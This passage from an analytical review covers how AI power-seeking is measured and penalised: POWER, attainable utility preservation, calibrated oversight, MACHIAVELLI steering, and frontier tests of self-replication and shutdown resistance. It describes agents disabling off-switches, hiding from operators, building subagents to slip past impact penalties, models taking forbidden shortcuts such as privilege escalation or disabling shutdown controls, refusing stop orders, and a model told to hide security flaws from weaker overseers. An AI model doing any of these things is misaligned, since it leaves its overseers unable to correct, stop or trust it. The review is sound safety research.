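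Finally, POWER describes one agent, and other people appear only as part of the environment. A rise in an AI system's POWER may therefore leave people worse off, or it may not. Tarsney gives the example of friends who are ordering a pizza and would all accept any topping that any one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order, in his sense. When people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person's power limits another's. Turner and colleagues say it is not yet clear when agents that seek POWER also tend to disempower others.

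### Comparing human and AI POWER

Later researchers extended POWER to a human and an AI system that act in the same world. They had a simulated human learn the best policy for each possible goal while the AI system moved at random. Then they froze those policies and had the AI system learn its best response. The human's POWER is the average reward that the frozen policies earn alongside the trained AI system, with the same corrections as in the original definition. The researchers used this procedure because there can be several pairs of policies in which each is optimal given the other, which would leave POWER undefined if it were based on such pairs.

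They tested this in a grid of nine squares, where each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions. The agents could share a square, so neither could block the other. An agent has the most options in the centre.

When the human and the AI system always had the same goal, the same positions gave both of them high POWER. The human had a POWER of 0.9206 in a corner with the AI system in the centre, and 0.9139 with the positions reversed. When their goals were independent, the correlation between their POWER scores across all 81 combinations of positions was about −0.5, and the human tended to have more POWER when the AI system had fewer options. The correlation between their POWER scores rose to zero only when their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

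These numbers come from one tiny world and depend on how the researchers mixed shared and independent goals. The human also can't adapt to the trained AI system, so the results may understate how much power people would keep. Still, the experiment shows that two agents can compete for power even when neither has a goal that opposes the other's.

The scores for shared goals also show that this measure of human power counts the results people receive, whether or not they control them. The human in the corner scores higher because the AI system is in a better position to get what they both want. If the AI system stopped accepting corrections but kept pursuing the same goals, the human's POWER would not fall. Someone using this score to check whether people were still in charge could therefore miss a loss of control.

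The correlation between goals is not a safe target either. Two agents' rewards can be highly correlated because they agree in most states, even if the few states that are best for the AI system are the worst for the human. An optimal AI system would then seek out those few states.

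## Attainable utility preservation as a penalty on gaining power

A designer who wants to discourage power-seeking could penalise an AI system whenever its POWER, its average ability to reach goals, increases. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is similar, but it uses a small set of goals instead of a whole distribution, and it penalises any increase or decrease in how well the system could pursue them. AUP is an impact measure, which scores how much an agent's action changes the world, or what the agent can achieve in it, relative to a baseline.

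*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) suggested an earlier impact measure based on the state of the world. It describes the universe by a huge number of varied, well-chosen variables and counts an action as low-impact if it hardly changes them. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, gives the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as possible variables. The difficulty is deciding how much each variable counts. The review repeats Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI system that works out that its actions will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact means displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth is trivial by comparison. Later measures are based instead on what the agent could still do after the action.

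### Choosing a baseline

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the design of an impact penalty into two separate choices: a baseline state to compare the world with, and a measure of how far the world has deviated from it.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while a robot crosses the room. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state. With this baseline, most of the penalties they tried led to what they call interference, in which the robot took the sushi off the belt although that had nothing to do with its task.

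An inaction baseline avoids interference by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. But when the robot's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end, the vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under several of the penalties, the robot collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior known as offsetting.

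The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. It penalizes a change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent has no reason to undo the change later. In the tests it led to neither interference nor offsetting. It still fails where doing nothing is disastrous. For an agent driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the penalty does not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

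### Relative reachability

The deviation measure also matters. One could penalise an agent if it can no longer get back to the baseline state, but then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which covers all states:

deviation = average over states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) is the reachability of state s from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already in s and 0 if the agent can never get there. Otherwise, it decreases with the number of steps needed to reach s. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. Pushing a box into a corner gets a larger penalty than pushing it sideways, because the agent can no longer reach any state where the box is elsewhere.

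Because of the max in the formula, relative reachability penalizes only losses. An agent that finds a master key and can then reach twice as many rooms receives no penalty. Relative reachability therefore discourages an agent from destroying options but not from gaining power.

### The AUP penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with goals and counted gains as well as losses. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task and can even be random. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

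PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no action)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal as well as possible. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SCALE(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, no action), so the penalty depends on the proportional change in the agent's abilities and not on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

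For example, suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, painting vases and keeping the floor clean. If it does nothing at this step, it could still earn a reward of 10 for each goal.

| Action | Value for painting | Value for cleaning | Losses only | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Spill paint | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap the mop for a second brush | 13 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
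| Take the master key | 14 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

SCALE is 20, so the penalty for taking the key is 6/20 of λ. Suppose the key would add 0.2 to the robot's reward for its real task. The robot takes it when λ is 0.5, because the penalty is only 0.15, but leaves it when λ is 1, because the penalty is 0.3. A penalty on losses alone would never discourage the robot from taking the key. The swap leaves the average value unchanged, so a penalty on changes in POWER over these two goals would not detect it. AUP does, because it uses absolute values, which keep the gain and the loss from cancelling.

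Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues argue that gains should count, even if it seems harmless for a robot to get better at what people want, because people must remain able to correct it. Suppose the robot predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. A robot that is off can achieve almost no goal, so hiding from its operators raises nearly all its auxiliary values. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. AUP penalises it heavily, and does the same if the robot switches itself off when nobody has asked it to. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every change can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

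### Tests in small grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five tiny grid worlds, each with one possible side effect. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. It received a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers scored the side effect at −2, but the agent did not observe this score. The standard settings were 30 random auxiliary rewards, a λ of 0.67 and a discount factor of 0.996.

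They then changed one design choice at a time. In the table, "yes" means that the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
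| AUP without a model of later steps | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The off-switch test is the only one of these tests that concerns power. An agent could finish its task only by disabling the switch. The full version of AUP left the switch alone and did not finish, while the version that counted only losses disabled it. The two agents differed only in whether the penalty counted gains, so this is good evidence for penalising gains, though only in a very simple world. Krakovna and colleagues found the same contrast with an inaction baseline, for both attainable utility and relative reachability.

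The two groups disagree about the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone with that baseline. The penalty's weight, λ, may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned it for each environment, and Turner and colleagues' agent also left the switch alone when λ was above 1.

Random auxiliary rewards worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so that protecting a few arbitrary goals also protects the one people care about.

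### Tests in larger worlds

The agents in these grid worlds could learn a value for every state, which is impossible in a larger world. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder test, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die on their own. They wrote that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to large worlds like this one.

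*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Agents earned points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The researchers measured side effects by how much an agent disturbed green cells, which its task reward ignored. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

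| Task | Reward under AUP | Side effects under AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells spawn at random | 111% | 39% |

An agent given a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, disturbed fewer green cells than the AUP agent in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. When yellow cells spawned at random, it usually earned no reward because it wandered erratically.

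The results are less stable than they appear in the table. In a separate set of runs on the easiest building task, AUP's standard settings left just over half of the side effects, instead of 28 percent. Side effects also tended to increase as the agents trained on a wider variety of levels. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worsened the results, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more rewards had helped in the grid worlds. As λ rose, the agent eventually stopped moving.

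Both sets of tests are now dated, since they used game-playing agents trained from scratch rather than systems built on language models. The larger tests also measured damage to green cells, not power. Turner's case for AUP as a way to prevent power-seeking therefore rests more on theory and the off-switch world than on the larger experiments.

### Abilities that no auxiliary goal needs

An action that leaves every Qᵢ unchanged has zero penalty, however large λ is. The power station example therefore applies to AUP as well as to POWER. If the auxiliary goals depend only on the electricity supply, the system can gain influence over the engineers without penalty, as long as that influence wouldn't help it change the supply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values do not reflect.

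They had earlier suggested choosing auxiliary goals related to the agent's work. An agent that has learned the values for handling vases, cleaning and making widgets would be penalized for anything that affects these activities. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about most, with weights learned from human feedback. Naiff and Goel propose training a model on people's ratings to judge impact, but warn that an agent might learn to manipulate this model.

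All three repairs bring back part of the problem AUP was supposed to avoid, because someone has to know which abilities matter. Using random goals doesn't require that knowledge, but it can protect only features that the agent's model of the world includes. In the larger tests, the auxiliary reward was a single number computed from the agent's view of the game, so AUP did not penalize any difference that left that number unchanged, both immediately and later.

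### Power held by other agents

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that an agent can get around such a penalty by creating a second agent, or subagent, to do the work. Suppose an AI system writes a program that will gather money and computers for the system's real goal and ignore any further instructions. The system can't redirect the program to paint vases or clean floors, so the system's own auxiliary values need hardly change. The program can become very powerful with little or no penalty to the system that wrote it.

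Naiff and Goel explain that building a subagent lets a system get around limits on gaining abilities, but not limits on losing them, because its own abilities can still fall. The workaround fails if the system controls the subagent, because the subagent's abilities then count as the system's own. Building the subagent must also be easy, but they report that this restriction is loose. They add that the system could instead persuade a person to do what it wants, gaining influence that AUP does not penalise.

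A possible repair is to return to measuring the world as a whole, as with Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables. Such a measure gives the same result whether the system or its subagent bought the computers. But the designers then need to choose the right variables and weights, and the orbit example shows how badly a natural choice can go wrong.

### Gains that come late or gradually

Turner and colleagues found another gap in the penalty when they tested it in their off-switch world, where the agent has two time steps in which to disable the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so its value for staying on hardly falls. The penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is therefore only 1. If AUP compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would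 be 250 at the discount factor used in the experiments. This is why AUP without a model of later steps failed the test.

The fix is to have the agent predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compare this with doing nothing throughout. By then the chance to disable the switch has gone, so the penalty is large. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues' version averages over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones, but their method of computing it works only in worlds without chance events.

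Looking ahead does not help if the opportunity stays open. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent controls a certain server, which takes 30 steps to reach. Controlling the server has a value of 250 for this goal, but the value is already about 222 before the agent sets out, because the formula assumes that the agent could start at once. The journey therefore adds only about 28, spread over 30 small penalties. A period of inaction beforehand changes little because the server is still there afterwards. The penalty treats power within easy reach almost like power the agent already has, as POWER does.

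Naiff and Goel discuss judging a whole plan at once instead of each action. This brings back some offsetting within the plan, which they think may be desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should also close it. But a plan to take over the server would still add only about 28.

### Effects of the scaling term

In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so every auxiliary value drops to zero and the penalty equals SCALE. Dividing by SCALE reduces this penalty to 1, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues found that an agent with a λ above 1 never finished. A designer can therefore start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

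The same division also limits the penalty for losing power. If all values are positive, an agent that destroys its ability to pursue any auxiliary goal receives a penalty of exactly λ. When λ is 0.67, a task worth 10 outweighs this penalty.

Scaling also reduces the penalty on further gains for an agent that already has a lot of power. The penalty for a gain of 1 is λ/10 if the agent's total value is 10, but only λ/1,000 if it is 1,000. Suppose 990 unforeseen opportunities arise one after another, and each adds 1 to a total that begins at 10. The penalties for taking them all add up to about 4.7λ, while the penalty for a single jump from 10 to 1,000 would be 99λ. Without the scaling term, the two totals would be the same.

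Turner and colleagues allow designers to divide by the penalty of some mild action instead, and their 2020 version drops SCALE and raises λ slowly during training. With either option, the designer still has to find a good λ. Naiff and Goel doubt that lowering λ step by step is safe, because there may be no setting at which the agent is both useful and harmless, and people may not foresee long-term effects that the agent can predict.

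### Adjusting the penalty during use

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026), Overman and Bayati list three limitations of AUP, none of them about omitted abilities. AUP requires the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, and does not guarantee any limit on how often violations occur.

Calibrated Collective Oversight replaces the auxiliary values in attainable utility preservation with scores from overseers, which can be small language models or simple checks. At each step, the main AI system proposes some actions, including a cautious baseline such as doing nothing, and rates their usefulness. An action's penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the absolute difference between its score and the baseline's score. The method picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

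After each action, the method observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and each safe action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel one violation, so the violation rate settles near one in twenty.

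The guarantee is that after t + 1 actions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀) ÷ η + 1) ÷ (t + 1)

λ₀ is the initial weight, and λ* is a weight at which the method always chooses the baseline. The baseline causes no loss by assumption, so λ can never rise much above λ*, and this limits the total loss. If λ* is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the average after 300 actions is at most 8.7 percent for a 5 percent target. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen.

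### How well it worked with language models

Overman and Bayati's main test used 300 real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers and judged every solution after seeing four random files from the project. The least thorough solution was the baseline.

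| Method | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but this is little evidence that the overseers helped, because λ rises after every flaw whether or not they noticed it. Comparing the method with chance is a better test. Someone who ignored the overseers and chose the most thorough solution in a random 9 percent of cases, and the baseline otherwise, would also accept about 5 percent flawed solutions and would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems. The overseers therefore added less than one percentage point to the share of problems solved. At the 25 percent target, they added about 1.2 points by the same calculation.

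The method's ability to adapt has better support. In another test, the chance of a hidden flaw jumped from 20 to 80 percent partway through. With a 5 percent target, the method accepted 6.1 percent flawed solutions during the dangerous period, compared with 18.2 percent for a majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold.

Overman and Bayati also tried two of the MACHIAVELLI text games. With a 10 percent target, the violation rate fell from 21.5 to 10.9 percent in one game and from 30 to 8.2 percent in the other. The reward fell by about 9 percent in the first and 24 percent in the second. A language model counted violations in 13 categories, such as deception and stealing, but no category covered gaining power as such.

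They compared their method directly with AUP in a grid world where an agent tries not to harm animals, which are common in summer and rare in winter. At nearly equal rates of harm, the agent using their method earned a reward of 70, and the agent using AUP with a fixed λ earned 62. In one winter run, the AUP agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row. The agent using their method explored nearly twice as many cells but did more harm, 55 compared with 19.

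### Whether the guarantee covers unseen harms

The guarantee limits only the loss that the designers measure. If a system makes its users more and more dependent on it and nobody records this as a loss, the average loss stays low and the bound holds. λ falls after every action without a recorded loss, so unrecorded harm weakens the penalty. In the general version, λ can drop below zero, which turns the penalty into a reward for actions that the overseers score differently from the baseline. Overman and Bayati prevented this in the programming test by keeping λ at zero or above.

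The guarantee extends to errors in the recorded loss. Random errors that average out matter less over time, but a consistent error can add its full size to the bound. If a harm with a loss of 1 is always recorded as 0, the error is as large as the harm, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Late recording is less serious. If losses are recorded up to D steps late, the bound rises by D ÷ (t + 1), which is small for a delay of ten steps but not for dependence that takes years to show.

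Designers may also record a harm that the overseers' scores do not reflect. The proof assumes that every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty. If all overseers give a manipulative answer the same score as the baseline, that answer's penalty is zero and no value of λ can rule it out. The violations would then continue as λ rose, and the system would become more cautious about everything else.

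Language models rarely give two answers exactly the same scores, so the assumption may hold through random variation alone. But λ* is then very high, and the method meets its target largely by choosing the baseline, so it does less useful work. Overman and Bayati show that the weight needed for safety is at most the largest gain in usefulness divided by the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If the smallest penalty is a hundredth as large, the weight may have to be a hundred times as high.

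They also say that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average. It raises λ only after a loss, which is too late if the loss is that the AI has gained power people can't take back.

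## How power is measured in language-model agents

MACHIAVELLI, the benchmark of text games that Overman and Bayati used in one of their tests, has its own power metric. The metric uses labels for what an agent's choices do in each scene of a story. This makes it easier to apply to agents that read and write text than POWER or an AUP penalty, which require a model of everything an agent could do.

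### Adding four kinds of power

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe the benchmark as 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, many of which offer the player a choice of actions. They define an agent's power as its ability to influence the state of the world, and give this formula for it:

power = average over playthroughs of (physical energy + money + wellbeing + social influence)

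Each of the four terms is a sum over all the scenes in a playthrough. The physical and money terms measure the physical and economic impact of the player's actions. The wellbeing term measures how well off everyone in the scene is, including the player. The social term depends on how many other characters the player directly influences and how much.

Adding scores for terms such as money and influence assumes a fixed exchange rate between them. A player who scores 8 for money and 2 for influence gets the same total as one who scores 2 for money and 8 for influence, which is right only if a point of money gives as much power as a point of influence. The sum also leaves out the extra power a player has when money and influence make each other more useful.

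The scale of the labels also affects how much each kind of power counts toward the total. Mujtaba and colleagues tested one agent that had 84 percent of a random player's score for social influence and between 97 and 104 percent for each of the three other kinds of power. The simple average of the four percentages is 96, but the reported total is 99 percent. Social influence therefore seems to count for less than the other kinds, although nobody appears to have intended this.

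The formula also measures the use of power more than the ability to use it. A king who does nothing for ten scenes adds little to his total, even if he could order an execution in any of them. Because the terms are sums, a long playthrough can score higher than a short one.

Some of the labels are also odd. In one game example from *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automatic detector on several benchmarks, the option flagged for power is to find a quiet spot for a nap, and the other is to pose as a rich person already on the guest list. The detector was 97 percent confident that posing was worse. The nap may have been flagged because it improves the player's own wellbeing. The paper concludes that the labels limit any detector's performance on this benchmark, as does the detector's tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list.

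The formula has no unit for information, access to places or systems, coordination with other agents, or control over one's own correction. The benchmark records spying, trespassing, manipulation and deception, but as ethical violations. If a player learns a secret by eavesdropping, the benchmark records the spying, but the secret adds to the player's power only if it later produces money, influence or another counted effect.

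### Steering agents away from power

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to reduce harmful behaviour in agents without retraining them. They started with one agent per game, each trained by reinforcement learning to score as many points as possible. They trained a separate classifier for each of 15 attributes: the four kinds of power, harm to other characters' wellbeing, and ten ethical violations. Each classifier reads a scene and an action and estimates whether its attribute is present.

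The steered agent chooses action a with probability

(1 − α) × P(a, trained agent) + α × P(a, classifier)

The classifier gives high probabilities to actions that seem free of the attribute. With α = 0, the classifier has no effect, and with α = 1, the agent ignores game points. For example, suppose the trained agent would kill a guard with probability 0.8 and sneak past with probability 0.2, while the classifier gives these options probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 0.5, the steered agent kills the guard with probability 0.45.

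The researchers used ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, including *Battlemage*, *Undercover Agent* and *A Midsummer Night's Choice*. They picked games that covered the attributes well and left out the longest ones to save training time. Each agent's scores are averages over ten playthroughs.

One comparison agent had an "artificial conscience": it was penalized during training for actions that a language model labeled immoral, harmful or power-seeking. Another, the oracle, used the benchmark's own labels instead of a classifier to avoid an attribute. The table gives points as a percentage of all available points, of which a random player earns 12.0 percent. Every other score is relative to the random player's, which is set at 100.

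| Measure | Trained agent | Steered, α = 0.5 | Steered, α = 1 | Artificial conscience | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game points | 29.7 | 15.6 | 11.9 | 27.7 | 13.1 |
| Wellbeing | 164 | 103 | 90 | 104 | 64 |
| Physical energy | 173 | 97 | 89 | 109 | 56 |
| Money | 151 | 91 | 92 | 113 | 39 |
| Social influence | 167 | 87 | 58 | 102 | 31 |
| **Total power** | 164 | 96 | 88 | 106 | 89 |
| Harm to others' wellbeing | 177 | 102 | 96 | 106 | 66 |
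| Trespassing | 197 | 93 | 83 | 102 | 44 |
| Spying | 130 | 91 | 78 | 111 | 44 |
| Stealing | 134 | 93 | 71 | 105 | 43 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 100 | 90 | 121 | 23 |
| Killing | 162 | 101 | 50 | 102 | 30 |
| Manipulation | 167 | 84 | 76 | 105 | 30 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 75 | 47 | 114 | 29 |
| Non-physical harm | 185 | 89 | 59 | 124 | 16 |
| Deception | 142 | 79 | 65 | 98 | 34 |
| Physical harm | 180 | 85 | 62 | 113 | 43 |
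| **All violations** | 162 | 100 | 95 | 106 | 82 |

The steered and oracle columns each combine several agents. The score for killing comes from an agent steered away from killing, and the score for money comes from one steered away from money. Each total is an average over the agents steered within that group. In the α = 1 column, every violation is at 90 or below but the total is 95, because an agent steered away from one violation still commits most of the others.

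The paper gives physical harm as 85 for α = 0.5 and 62 for α = 1 in one set of figures, but as 104 and 91 in another. The lower figures fit better with the results for other values of α. The reductions in money, stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant, partly because the trained agents' scores varied widely between games.

Mujtaba and colleagues also tried agents based on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. They told one agent only to do well in the game, and another to be good and not "power-hungry". Both earned about as many points as a random player, and their total power scores were 101 and 99. Because these agents played no better than chance, their scores give little evidence about whether a capable language model would seek power.

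### How much of the reduction came from steering

Mujtaba and colleagues report that steering with α = 0.5 reduced the agent's power from 164 to 96, but its game points also fell by almost half. They also ran an experiment with the classifiers reversed to favour power. Its results suggest that the earlier drop in power happened mostly because the agent played worse, not because the classifier steered it away from power.

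| α | Total power, steered away from power | Total power, steered toward power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 164 | 164 |
| 0.2 | 103 | 109 |
| 0.4 | 99 | 111 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 113 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 113 |

Even when the classifiers favoured power, the total fell from 164 to 109 at α = 0.2. Game points fell from 29.7 to about 19 in both directions. Mixing in any other set of preferences probably disrupts the trained agent's learned plans, and in these games an agent needs plans to gain much power. It is fairer to compare the two directions at the same α. They differ by 6 points at α = 0.2 and 23 points at α = 0.8.

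The artificial conscience did better in one respect, reducing total power to 106 while the agent kept 93 percent of its points. The agent had learned to play under a penalty, so it could look for plans that scored well with less power.

### Whether reducing one attribute increased others

The totals allow a rough check on whether the agents replaced one kind of power with another. The oracle reduced whichever kind it was avoiding to an average of 47, but its total power was still 89. If each kind made up a quarter of the total, the other three kinds would average about 103, close to a random player's level. The same calculation gives about 97 for the steered agents at α = 0.5 and 90 at α = 1. So neither steering nor the oracle clearly increased the other kinds of power. However, the kinds are not weighted exactly equally, and an average could hide a rise in one of them.

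Neth, Russell, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell all discussed systems that optimise a proxy, which these agents did only in a limited way. The oracle and the agents with α = 1 gained nothing from game points, so they had no incentive to make up for lost power. The agents with α = 0.5 still favoured points, but they had finished learning before the steering began and could not discover new ways of getting them. The agent with the artificial conscience learned under a penalty, but that penalty covered power in general. A direct test would use the benchmark's existing labels to train agents with a penalty on money alone, then compare their influence with that of agents trained without the penalty.

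The most worrying result is that, across the steered agents, killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and the four kinds of power tended to rise and fall together, while deception and spying moved in the opposite direction. Mujtaba and colleagues think this reflects how the games are written, since a player can often lie to a guard instead of killing him. Lying is usually the better choice in that case, but deception and spying are also ways of gaining information and trust, which have no unit of their own in the power formula. An agent steered away from measured power may therefore gain more of the kinds the formula leaves out.

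The correlations do not show that this happened, because they are consistent with an agent that spies less than the original trained agent but more than an agent steered away from something else. In one of the paper's charts, steering the agent away from deception also reduced several other violations. Some violations fell less when the agent was steered away from two at once. Deception fell to 79 when it was the only target, but never below 88 when the agent also had to avoid physical or non-physical harm.

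### Tests of frontier systems in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators of frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, usually run separate tests related to power rather than producing one number for it. They test capability, or what a system can do, by measuring abilities that could give it power, and propensity, or what it tends to do, by looking for attempts to gain power.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, includes tests of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. The tests come from AISI's RepliBench benchmark, which covers four areas: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a secure system, running the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 task groups, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent.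 By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent.

RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for self-replication, tests each step separately, often with simulated versions of banks and cloud providers. AISI therefore treats failure as more informative than success. A model that can't do the individual steps probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to put them together. The models tested when AISI introduced the benchmark could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled to pass the identity checks that financial services require. AISI judged that they were still unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. However, failing an identity check doesn't rule out replication, because a system with enough influence over a person could ask that person to pass the check.

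The same report also covers cybersecurity, which is relevant to power because a system that can break into computers can gain access, data and processing time. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks. By 2025, the best models completed about half, and one was the first to complete a task that would typically require an expert with more than ten years' experience. AISI also raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points just by giving it better instructions and tools. A capability score therefore applies to a model with a particular set of tools, and the same model may have more power after someone connects it to better ones. The figures go no later than 2025, so they probably understate what later models can do.

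Propensity tests place a model in a situation where gaining power would help it and record what it does. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office tasks that each had an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, a model could prevent a budget shortfall by requesting an extension or by moving credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts included using an account with higher privileges, disabling shutdown controls, and leaving hidden notes for later sessions. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those runs.

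The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure was blocked and a model could finish the task only by taking the forbidden shortcut. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the idea that power-seeking depends on what a task requires, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that the behaviour does not necessarily result from planning against people's interests. They scored the state of the computer after each run, which avoids relying on an AI judge but misses effects that leave no trace there. None of the seven tasks tested whether a model would gain influence over people.

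Some tests use direct questions about power. *Cortex* (2026) uses an AI judge to rate a model's answers on a single scale for power, influence and resources, from 1 (clearly rejecting them) to 4 (strongly wanting them). The score measures what a model writes about power, so a model could score 1 while running a company's entire payment system.

### A refusal to stop that did not count as power

Language models were rarely scored as power-seeking in *SysAdmin*, the test in which they ran a Linux computer, but they far more often refused orders to abandon their work. During some tasks, the researchers sent the model a security alert giving this order, with a code that the model's original instructions had named as proof of authenticity. Azarm and colleagues recorded refusals as "resistance to goal modification" and did not include them in the power-seeking score.

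| Model | Corrected power-seeking rate | Average score for resistance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.00 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks worst by one measure and nearly the best by the other. Much of its power-seeking may also have been confusion. It often finished a task, predicted its next instructions, and began the next task on the list without waiting for them. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low power-seeking rate but rejected 60 to 70 percent of the alerts.

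The same paper defines power-seeking to include resisting termination, so the refusals arguably belong in the score. But there is a reasonable case for leaving them out. The alerts arrived as ordinary user messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 both treated them as attempted tricks. An attacker could easily control a model that obeyed every message claiming to be a security alert. The refusals therefore show that people could not reliably stop these models this way, but not that the models were trying to keep power. The first fact may matter more for a metric of people's power over AI systems.

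The score also leaves out some unnecessary use of administrator privileges, because the researchers told their AI judges to ignore it where it was standard practice. Power-seeking was also more common on harder tasks. Models showed it 8.7 percent of the time when a task took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent when it took five or fewer. The average rate therefore depends on how many hard tasks a benchmark contains.

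### What has no agreed measure

Results from these tests can't be added up or compared directly. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues make this point about their own rate and those from earlier propensity tests, which define the behaviour differently and count different things. There is also no common scale for a 60 percent success rate on replication tasks and a 5 percent rate of forbidden shortcuts.

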